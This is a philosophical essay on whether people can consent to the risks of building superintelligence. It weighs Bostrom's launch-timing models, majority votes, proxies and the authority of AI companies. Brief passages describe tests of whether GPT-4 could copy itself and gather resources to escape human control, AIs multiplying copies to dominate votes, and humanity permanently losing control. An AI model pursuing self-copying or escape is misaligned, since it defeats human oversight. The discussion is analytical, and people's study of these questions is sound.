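Karl's neighbours can object that his gamble offers them nothing, since he is the one who wants to be uploaded. Suppose the same AI would also cure their diseases and reverse their ageing. Each neighbour would then have a small chance of dying early and a large chance of living for centuries. Frick asks whether a gamble improves each person's prospects. This one might, so it is much harder to reject than the original.

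### Surgery or roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this case for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every kind of intellectual work. Critics have compared building it to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient may live a few more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The patient might die during surgery but could gain many years of better health.

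Everyone alive is in a similar position, because ageing will kill them if nothing else does. Bostrom replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure diseases and restore old people to youthful vigour.

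He is right that the benefits matter. Surgery may cure a patient who survives it, whereas a player who survives Russian roulette is no better off. But the fact that people will die anyway does not make it acceptable to endanger them. It is wrong to shoot a ninety-year-old even though she has little time left. The case for taking the risk must therefore rest on how much people stand to gain.

### The break-even risk

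Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that after a success, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for about another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if

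*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, the launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below about 97 per cent. Even a 95 per cent risk would leave people with 70 expected years instead of 40. But the 70 years is an average, and each person would have 19 chances in 20 of dying at once and one chance in 20 of living for many centuries.

The threshold depends heavily on how much people would gain from success. If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one third. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to two thirds. Even one third is thousands of times higher than the risks regulators usually accept.

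### What the later models add

So far, the only options have been to launch now or never. Developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer, as a patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon, though some people would die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of catastrophe fall over time. Waiting is then worthwhile for roughly as long as it improves a person's overall chance of living to see a successful launch. The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

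(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a success (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should come when that risk has reached 19 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, this would take 9.4 years. The wait can be shorter if progress is faster, because the work is finished sooner, or if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

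Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. *Discounting* gives less weight to later years. At 3 per cent a year, a year a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. Next, he supposes that life after a success is twice as good as life now. Finally, he uses a *concave* utility function, in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. This reflects how few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately.

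Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The thresholds follow from Bostrom's formulas, and the delays are his own results for a risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
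| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With life twice as good after success | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| With concave utility | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the threshold. It shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years to about 18. The 97 per cent figure therefore applies only to people who care as much about a year in the distant future as about next year.

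The calculations also overstate how many people would die during a short delay. They give everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths annually. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people are young enough to survive the next few years. If the first year of waiting cuts a 20 per cent risk of extinction by a tenth, the risk falls by two percentage points, which prevents 160 million expected deaths. That barely makes up for the people who die waiting in Bostrom's model, but easily does so at the real death rate.

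In his more detailed models, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build the system from any pause before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists, because researchers can test it and use it in their work. In one scenario, developers would normally need five years to build the system, and the initial risk is 20 per cent. The best plan would be to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers safety tests, which would let developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

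Bostrom limits his analysis to people who already exist, leaves future generations and digital minds for other work, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire, such as research moving into secret or military projects or a temporary ban becoming permanent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

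In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is infuriated by these limits, which he thinks let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion whenever anyone challenges it. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first. That is a little harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold. But Bostrom also states as his own view that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and a reader could easily take that as his verdict on the whole question.

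### One operation, different patients

Bostrom recognises that the best launch date differs from person to person. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and some of them cannot wait long. If society gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, as many philosophers think it should, the best date for society as a whole is probably earlier too.

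An invented example shows how sharp the conflict can be. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with *L* years left gains years of life on average if the risk of extinction is below 20/(*L* + 20). In a rich country, someone with 9 years left might be about eighty, and would gain at any risk below about 69%. Someone with 70 years left might be about ten, and would gain only if the risk were below about 22%.

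| Years left without AI | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy | Expected years left at a 30% risk | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 69% | 20.3 | +11.3 |
| 40 | 33% | 42 | +2 |
| 70 | 22% | 63 | −7 |

At a 30 per cent risk, the gamble looks mildly beneficial for the person with an average 40 years left, who gains two years, but the old person gains eleven years and the child loses seven. At a 50 per cent risk, it would still be a good bet for the old person, but the child would lose 25 years.

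If success gave everyone 1,400 years, even the child would gain at any risk below 95 per cent, but the child and the person with 9 years left would still disagree about when to launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula then gives no delay for the older person and a delay of about 14 years for the child, by which time the older person would probably be dead.

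Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but living much longer adds little. This view would favour the young and a later launch. He objects that old age is now full of illness and loneliness, which a successful AI could relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

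Love between generations does not settle when to develop superintelligence either. A grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandson's sake, while he may want to hurry for hers, and Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. One patient can have surgery tomorrow while another waits for a better surgeon, but superintelligence would affect everyone at once, so individuals could not choose their own timing.

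### When the patient says no

A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is certain that the operation would add thirty years to the patient's life. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1914 that adults of sound mind have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Justifying the risk of surgery therefore requires both the expected benefit and the patient's agreement, but Bostrom's calculations concern only the benefit.

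Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection in discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thought the paper left the timing of the surgery to a utilitarian planner and ignored the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that people can study the trade-offs to inform it without settling who should decide. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but they can only inform consent, and nobody has asked the people at risk for theirs.

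Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. His only evidence is that people risk their lives every day for lesser pleasures. Even if he is right that people would agree if asked, their consent is only hypothetical.

In a 1973 essay on John Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a man would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday, before he found out that it was valuable, that does not entitle anyone to take it from him for 100 dollars on Wednesday. Dworkin accepted that an imaginary agreement can help show that an arrangement is fair, but then its fairness, not the agreement, justifies it. By the same reasoning, Decker's imaginary agreement does not waive anyone's claim. At most, it suggests that the gamble would be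 good for people, which Bostrom's figures are already meant to show.

Doctors sometimes rely on hypothetical consent. If an unconscious patient is bleeding to death, they operate, because they cannot ask or wait and nearly everyone would want them to. But they may not ignore a refusal they know about. In 1979, a Canadian doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman, Georgette Malette, who was carrying a signed card that refused it on religious grounds. He may well have saved her life, but the Ontario courts held him liable for battery.

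Superintelligence is unlike an emergency with an unconscious patient, because most adults are conscious and able to answer. Asking them would take time, but Bostrom himself often finds that a delay of months or years is worthwhile. Young children are more like the unconscious patient because they cannot give valid consent, but they also have the most to gain from waiting.

Some people have in effect refused already. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. The signatories chose to sign, so they may not represent most people, and some of them might accept the gamble on better terms. But it would be hard to claim that they have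 hypothetically agreed to a launch on the present terms.

Häggström's guess is the opposite of Decker's. He suggests that an average person would think it crazy to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to reply that such people are confused about what they really want. He does not object to all paternalism, but he objects to a kind that might kill everybody. His guess has no more evidence behind it than Decker's, which is a good reason to ask people. Häggström wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

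A defender of Bostrom can reply that dying people who would accept the gamble have not consented to waiting either. If superintelligence could have saved them, a year's delay might result in tens of millions of preventable deaths. This is a strong reason to speed up safety research and ordinary medicine. But failing to remove a danger is different from imposing one. A surgeon, for example, may not save a willing patient with an operation that might also kill an unwilling patient in the next bed.

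### What people want besides more years

Life expectancy also leaves out much of what people care about. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit mentioned people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but noted that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch. He thought AI might explain the world better than anyone can now. He said the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he might never write.

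Another commenter objected that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have risked humanity's future for very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments, too, spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. Someone else cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. These are fair reasons to doubt that most people would sacrifice much for the distant future.

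But even a modest sacrifice would make a large difference. One commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

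The averages also depend on everyone getting the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires received 1,400 years, the average for the whole world would rise by less than five hours, and everyone would have risked death so that a few could live longer. One commenter raised this possibility, and another feared that powerful people would use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude, which might be worse than death. Bostrom's paper does not cover how countries and individuals would share the gains.

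Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years is therefore just as good as taking a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. A commenter called the first option horrible and argued that the second is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, since it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

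Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the two deals differ in how unequal people's lives turn out. His reply is fair, but in it he concedes that a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a risk.

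A surgeon should also tell a patient about other treatments. Some commenters suggested research on ageing, or preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer, though he thinks research on ageing has been slow. According to his paper, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AI if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years.

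### A gamble for the living

This argument does not support successionists. Even Häggström, who finds its conclusion abhorrent, points out that Bostrom has not sided with people who want AIs to replace humanity. Bostrom's reason for taking the risk is that people now alive could live much longer. If a successful launch meant their deaths, the 1,400 years in his formula would become zero, and no risk would be acceptable. The happiness of the artificial minds could not offset that loss, because he counts only people who already exist.

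A successionist might promise the extra centuries of life through uploading, but that would help only if people survive the procedure, which Torres doubts.

The case is harder if humanity dwindles. Suppose everyone alive received centuries of healthy life and then nobody had any more children. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future people, so it would give this outcome the same value as one in which humanity continued, despite the loss to anyone who longs for grandchildren.

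## Could humanity as a whole agree to be replaced?

Only individual people can accept or refuse a successor, so "humanity agreed" must be shorthand for something individuals did. It could mean that everyone said yes, that most people did, that representatives agreed on their behalf, or that each person chose privately and the choices added up. Each of these can settle some shared decisions, but accepting a successor could end the lives of people who said no or said nothing.

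### Everyone says yes

Unanimous consent is the only procedure that leaves nobody with a complaint. If all eight billion people actually consented to a 10 per cent risk of extinction, each would have waived their own claim against it.

In practice, humanity could never agree unanimously to be replaced. About 2.4 billion people are under eighteen, and many of them are too young to consent. Roughly four babies are born every second, so any agreement would be out of date before everyone could be asked. A single refusal would also stop the project, whether it came from faith, fear or the hope of a bribe. And unanimity favours people who prefer things as they are, because any one of them could block a dying woman who would gladly take the gamble.

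In medicine, informed consent includes the right to refuse. Häggström reports a dilemma that Hansson saw in applying this to large engineering projects. If everyone affected had the right to refuse, any one of them could veto the project, which would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people. But without the veto, Hansson thinks, the procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical model of consent does not suit projects on this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

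The dilemma is less troubling for projects that risk extinction than for dams or power stations. Giving everyone a veto over every project is a bad idea mainly because it would block thousands of useful ones. A veto only over projects with a serious chance of killing everyone would block very few, and majorities could still decide the rest. People would have to agree on what counts as a serious chance, and the delay would harm those whom a successful AI would have saved.

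Häggström's alternative also gives people something different from consent. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) describes ten ways humanity might end. In one, elected governments stumble into a nuclear war that kills everyone. The elections give the governments' decisions some legitimacy, but the voters never agreed to extinction and may not have agreed to the war. An election about AI could likewise make a decision legitimate without the consent of those who lost.

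### Ninety per cent in favour

Suppose every adult on Earth votes on whether to start an AI that would cure ageing but has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Nobody cheats, everybody understands the question, and 90 per cent vote yes.

| | People | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who vote yes | 5.04 billion | 504 million |
| Adults who vote no | 0.56 billion | 56 million |
| Children, who have no vote | 2.4 billion | 240 million |
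| Total | 8 billion | 800 million |

Even with this landslide, only 63 per cent of the people at risk have agreed. The other 2.96 billion have refused or had no vote, and they account for 296 million of the expected deaths.

Like Karl's admirers, people who vote for humanity to be replaced waive only their own claims. Most people accept this reasoning in smaller cases. For example, ninety-nine villagers have no right to take the hundredth villager's organs by vote, even if the count is fair and many of them need transplants. For the same reason, many constitutions prevent an ordinary majority from removing certain rights.

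Majorities often expose dissenters to a risk of death. When a parliament raises the speed limit, some of the people who die as a result will have opposed it. A country that votes to resist an invasion endangers its pacifists too. If such votes are legitimate, a right to life cannot rule out every risk to dissenters.

In the invasion, however, surrender may be dangerous for the pacifists as well. When every option is dangerous, nobody can insist on a safe one, so a vote is a reasonable way to choose. If an asteroid had a 30 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and the only way to divert it were to start an AI with a 10 per cent chance of doing the same, starting the AI would make everyone safer, including people who voted against it. A 90 per cent vote would surely be enough to go ahead, and a bare majority might be.

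The vote on curing ageing is different because most people who vote no could otherwise expect to live for decades. They may refuse, as a patient may refuse surgery.

The losers of an ordinary vote can also try again. Someone who opposes a new motorway can campaign for the next government to close it, and this is a large part of why people accept majority decisions they think are mistaken. After extinction there would be no next vote, and people who had voted yes could not change their minds either.

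A defender of majority rule might reply that a large enough good can override rights, as McCarthy and Thomson believe, and that a 90 per cent vote is evidence of a very large good. The vote is some evidence that most voters expect to gain, but little evidence of how much the others stand to lose. A majority might be entitled to accept a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction for everybody, much as it accepts the risks of traffic. But if the risk is 10 per cent, and refusing it carries no comparable danger, the vote cannot make up for the missing consent of nearly three billion people.

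### Who should have a vote?

No existing election includes every adult on Earth. Electorates are mostly geographical, and in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin thinks it once made sense for people who live near one another to decide things together, because they tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more matters and with more certainty. But distance mattered only because it went along with these features, and governments and companies can now change lives on other continents. Goodin therefore turns to principles that ignore distance. One is the all-affected principle, that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*).

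By this standard, neither the voters of California nor those of the whole United States could authorise a successor, because a Mongolian herder who has never used a computer has as much to lose as an engineer in San Francisco. A rival principle gives a say to everyone whom a law binds. Goodin points out that this would also extend the vote abroad, since states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who forge their currency. But a company that releases a dangerous AI makes no law, so this principle might give the herder no say.

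The all-affected principle settles only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote. As Goodin says, other principles must determine which matters those are. Giving the herder a vote does not by itself entitle the rest of humanity to outvote him about his life.

*Defining the demos* recommends limiting what a group of voters may do to outsiders, instead of letting more people vote. A group may run its own affairs, but it may not harm outsiders, just as a person may not injure others. This limit would stop a single country from approving a dangerous successor, without a world election. However, it would not protect people inside the group who lose the vote, and a vote of all humanity would have no outsiders. Outvoted people would need individual rights to protect them.

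Perhaps each person's vote should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects them, a rule Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*. If the stake is the number of years a person might lose, someone with 50 years left would have more than five times the voting power of someone with nine. But Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests measuring a stake by the largest difference between the possible outcomes for that person. If success would give everyone 1,400 years and failure would kill them at once, both people have 1,400 years at stake and their votes should count equally.

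Angell and Huseby also discuss giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among many decisions. People who cared most about survival could then use all of their voting power on the decision about replacement. Anyone who saved votes for later decisions would be relying on humanity still existing to make them.

### Future people

Tännsjö presents an argument that seems to refute the all-affected principle, which is that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. The argument is that political decisions affect future people, who cannot take part in them, so the principle requires the impossible. Some philosophers have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, but Tännsjö objects that people who do not exist yet cannot hold their representatives to account.

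His own answer is that the principle does not require giving people in the distant future a say, because, given the non-identity problem, political decisions make hardly any of them better or worse off.

Beard and Kaczmarek would disagree, since they reject the assumption that merely possible people cannot have complaints. But giving possible people a vote would not settle whether to build a successor. In the earlier worked example, 100 billion more humans would live if humanity carried on, and 500 billion artificial minds would live if it dwindled. The two groups could never exist together, so delegates for the future humans would vote against replacement and those for the artificial minds would vote for it. Whoever allocated the seats would therefore decide the outcome. With one seat for every billion lives, the artificial minds would win by 500 to 100, and with equal seats for the two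 groups, the vote would be a tie.

Tännsjö still thinks some ways of treating the future are wrong. Leaving dangerous nuclear waste, for example, can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. He thinks such questions have right answers, and that a vote can help people find them. This use of voting rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. Suppose each voter independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right. The majority among 1,001 voters is then right about 74 per cent of the time, and the majority among 10,001 voters about 98 per cent. If each voter has only a 49 per cent chance, the majority among 10,001 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

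Nobody knows if voters would have a better than 50 per cent chance of correctly judging whether a successor would be conscious and happy. Their mistakes might not be independent either, because billions of people could have learned the same wrong idea from the same films or chatbots. And even if the majority were right about which outcome is better, those who voted no would still not have consented.

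### AI systems as voters

If any existing AI systems have interests that matter morally, they are in a different position from minds that nobody has built, because a handover or a ban on advanced AI could change how they live or whether they continue to run. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Laws and social rules govern her life, but she cannot vote, own property or freely sign a contract, and the company that made her does not let her develop political views in case they annoy its customers. If Emma existed, the all-affected principle would seem to give her a say.

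AIs' votes would be hard to count fairly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most of the power to the minds that copied themselves fastest. If one mind doubled its number of copies every day, they would outnumber humans after 33 days. People could instead give AIs a fixed share of the votes, but then the size of the share might decide the result.

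It would also be hard to know whether an AI's vote was its own. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim experiences or rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that developers might train AIs to prefer servitude. An AI might therefore vote to serve humans forever, or to replace them, only because its developers had trained it to. Even a sincere vote, like a human's, would waive only the voter's own claims.

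### Consenting on behalf of others

Parents often make serious decisions for their children, but a proxy must normally choose what is good for the person they represent, or what that person would have wanted. A mother may agree to an operation with a 10 per cent risk of death if her son's disease is more likely to kill him, but she may not agree to it so that surgeons can use his organs to save five other children. The impersonal case for a successor appeals to the happiness of other minds, so it gives parents no authority to accept extinction for a child.

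Parents might have more authority over a gamble that could lengthen their child's life, but only if it were a good bet for the child. As in the earlier example of a 30 per cent risk, a gamble that raises a parent's life expectancy can lower the child's, so the parent has a conflict of interest. When a guardian's interests conflict with a child's in a legal case, courts often appoint somebody else to represent the child. The same concern applies to people with advanced dementia, whose relatives may be hoping for cures for their own illnesses, and to isolated tribes that nobody can safely contact.

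Governments also accept risks for the people they represent, such as when they approve a vaccine or go to war. But they have this authority in order to protect those people and their interests, and it would be strange if it included permission to end them all. Akova adds that even an elected government may lose its legitimacy during the events that lead to extinction. An agreement among all the world's governments would be better than a decision by one company, but many of those governments have never faced a free election.

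Tännsjö reports that supporters of reserved seats for future generations compare the representatives to trustees who look after money for unborn descendants. A trustee can sell the family house if the descendants will be better off with the proceeds. But if a trustee for future humans approved their replacement, there would be no descendants to benefit.

### If nobody had children

No one needs a proxy if people decide only about their own lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes an imaginary world in which everyone freely chooses not to have children, knowing that humanity will die out and preferring this to the alternative. Shiller's gradual replacement could happen this way, with artificial minds taking over as the population fell.

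Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, explain why philosophers disagree about extinction that results from everyone choosing not to have children. Equivalence theorists would see nothing bad or wrong in it, since many people think nobody does wrong by remaining childless, whatever their reason. Doctors might even have to help bring about extinction by providing contraception to everyone who asked for it. By contrast, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Kellis and Torres worry that health workers who agreed with him might try to keep people from getting contraceptives.

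The crime Sidgwick saw in a universal refusal to have children would be a strange one, because its only victims would be people who never exist. Preventing it by force would create real victims, because it would require making women bear children against their will.

The last generation might have a better complaint. If births stopped tomorrow, today's babies would reach eighty with nobody younger to grow their food or nurse them, and they would not have chosen this. In *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?* (2015), the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that people have a collective responsibility to have enough children to prevent great harm of this kind. She thinks states could legitimately offer incentives and perhaps use coercion if too few people volunteered, though with significant moral drawbacks.

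Capable robots would weaken her argument, since they could farm and nurse. This is one way a successor makes dying out easier to justify. It is less clear that robots could relieve the last people's loneliness, or the loss of purpose that Scheffler expects.

Gheaus also argues that raising children is central to most people's idea of a good life, so each generation owes the next what it needs to raise children and to give the generation after that the same chance. Sterilisation would break this duty, but voluntary childlessness need not, because people could still change their minds and have children for about forty or fifty years after the last birth.

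However, people who want children might not feel free to have them. Suppose a woman of thirty wants a child but thinks it would be cruel to raise one without any friends of its own age. Her neighbours have not wronged her by having no children, because they did not owe her child playmates. But she has not agreed to extinction. If enough people were in her position, humanity could die out through free choices even though most people wanted it to continue.

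Kaczmarek and Beard have argued that the dead also have a claim, because people who made sacrifices for later generations entrusted them with a duty to make those sacrifices as worthwhile as possible. That duty would be a reason to keep humanity going. Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She adds that the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence can be an important benefit. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom got what he wanted if they were free, whether or not they had children.

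Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, argues that there is reason to regret extinction because humanity has begun long projects that it has not finished, with science as the main example. This reason does not depend on a debt to the dead. Knutzen stresses progress towards something new, whereas Scheffler stresses the wish to preserve what people already value. Knutzen thinks the wish for a just society is a reason to make society just if the species continues, but not a reason to prolong the species.

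A successor might complete some of this work. Even if no machine could, an unfinished theory would hardly oblige anyone to have children.

### Agreeing to humanity's end and agreeing to die

People can accept the end of humanity without accepting their own deaths. In one of Akova's cases, the last handful of people on Earth see no more meaning in humanity's continuation, so they all volunteer for sterilisation and live out their lives. In two other cases, the same programme goes wrong and kills everyone, painfully in one and painlessly in the other. As Akova puts it, these people consented to the end of humanity "but not their own end". The painless version is less terrible, but they didn't consent to that either.

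The table separates the two kinds of consent in five of the scenarios.

| What happens | Did people agree to humanity's end? | Did they agree to die? |
|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation works as planned | Yes | No, and it does not kill them |
| Sterilisation kills everyone by mistake | Yes | No |
| People facing ecological collapse choose a painless death together | Yes | Yes |
| People upload themselves until no biological human is left | Each agreed to their own move | Unclear, because uploading may be death |
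| A small group secretly gasses everyone, including itself | Only the group did | Only the group did |

Akova counts the uploading case as consensual. But the last people to upload may have wanted to stay and uploaded only because their towns had emptied.

A person can also give one kind of consent without the other. A woman who votes for the 10 per cent gamble because she wants to live to 1,000 accepts a risk to her own life, but she may still be horrified by the thought of humanity ending. A childless man of seventy-five may be content for humanity to die out after him but unwilling to risk his own life. If people voted only on whether they wanted "a future with a successor", both might vote yes while agreeing to different things.

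Akova says that it would be paternalistic to prevent an extinction that people had explicitly asked for. That seems true of the successful sterilisation. An outsider would have no more right to stop those people than to stop a couple from choosing not to have children. However, the example depends on the group being small and everyone in it volunteering. If one person refused, protecting that person from the others would not be paternalistic.

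### Arrangements that do not need unanimity

People could instead hand over control in steps they can reverse. They might let AIs run the electricity grid for five years, then vote on whether to continue before handing over anything else. The losers of each vote could hope to win the next, as in an ordinary democracy.

This works only as long as people can take the power back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost the practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A legal right to end the handover would then be worthless. After twenty years, perhaps no engineer would remember how to run the grid without AI, or the AIs might control the machines that count the votes. If nobody can contain the successor, switching it on could be enough to lose control permanently.

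People could also live apart. Those who want a successor could build one on Mars, or those who do not could keep a continent where humans make all the decisions. Separation often works for groups with different religions or ways of life, as long as they do not interfere with each other and members are free to leave. But distance would give little protection against a superhuman AI, which could send messages to Earth, persuade people to work for it and eventually build ships. If the AI could not be confined to Mars, the settlers would be imposing a risk on everyone on Earth, and the limit in *Defining the demos* would forbid them to build it.

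Another possibility is to guarantee land, energy and the freedom to raise families to everyone who refuses to be replaced. Bostrom's galactic preserve is the largest version of this proposal. A reliable guarantee would meet most of the objections of those who refuse. They would no longer belong to the leading civilisation, but it is doubtful that anyone has a right to belong to it.

The guarantee would be hard to make reliable. In 1868, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota by treaty. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The Lakota could at least go to court, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation. Humans would have no court with power over a successor stronger than all of them. Engineers might try to build the promise into the successor's values, but if they failed, the people who had refused the risk would still bear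 it.

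## Who decides at present, and with what authority?

A few companies are deciding whether to build a superintelligence, though no vote or treaty has settled whether anyone may. They are deciding in stages, as they train a model, test it, release it and use it to help build the next one. Any of these steps could change everyone's risk of extinction, and outsiders usually hear about them afterwards.

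### The people who decide

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its staff considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, two abilities that would help an AI escape human control. According to Häggström, they concluded that it probably could not yet, but that the risks needed further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. Nothing terrible happened, but the company that judged the remaining uncertainty acceptable had built the model and hoped to profit from it.

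Governments could overrule such decisions. President Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House in September 2026, but Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that his administration has largely backed away from regulating AI. Leaving the companies alone is also a choice, and few governments can make it, because most countries have no leading AI company.

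Investors rarely decide whether to release a particular model, but they help decide whether a company can afford to build the next one. Their claim to a say comes from ownership. The owners of a chemical works are entitled to its profits and to some influence over what it makes, but not to poison the town downstream.

Researchers have a smaller share of the power, though no company could build these systems if enough of them refused. In *Building an unpopular world*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable, and agreed that people should be angry with him for helping to develop it. He added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." He was talking about jobs, but AI developers are just as removed from the people whose lives they put at risk.

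### Do they have the right to decide?

Developers know far more than the public about how their systems work, which helps them estimate the danger, but this knowledge doesn't give them the authority to accept the risk for others. An engineer may be the only person who knows that a balcony has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. She has a duty to warn her guests, and her knowledge doesn't give her the right to hold a party on it without telling them. Developers don't even have a figure like hers, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI.

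The companies can also point out that they are breaking no law. American companies need no licence to train or release a model. But something can be legal only because lawmakers have not dealt with it yet. For decades the law allowed oil companies to sell leaded petrol, although the children who breathed the fumes had not agreed to the risk.

Many developers also mean well. Fortune (2025) reports that Dario Amodei traces his sense of urgency to the death of his father in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 per cent within three or four years. His experience shows that delay can kill people. But wanting to save a life did not excuse the doctor who gave Georgette Malette blood she had refused. Well-meaning developers may also favour artificial minds over humanity, as Hendrycks fears utilitarians in AI companies will.

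Another argument is that someone else will build superintelligence anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei wrote that humanity is entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". If superintelligence is inevitable, a careful company might reduce the danger by building it first. Suppose its AI would carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a reckless rival's 20 per cent. If the careful company's success kept the rival from building anything, going first would halve everyone's risk. People would then be choosing between two dangers, as in the asteroid example, and the company would have a strong case.

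But if the rival also built its AI, and the two risks were independent, the total would be 28 per cent, which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out. The argument works only if the first company can stop the others, which would take enormous power that nobody has given it either. A company leader who sincerely believes that rivals leave no choice also has a reason to support rules that would stop all of them at once.

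### The unilateralist's curse

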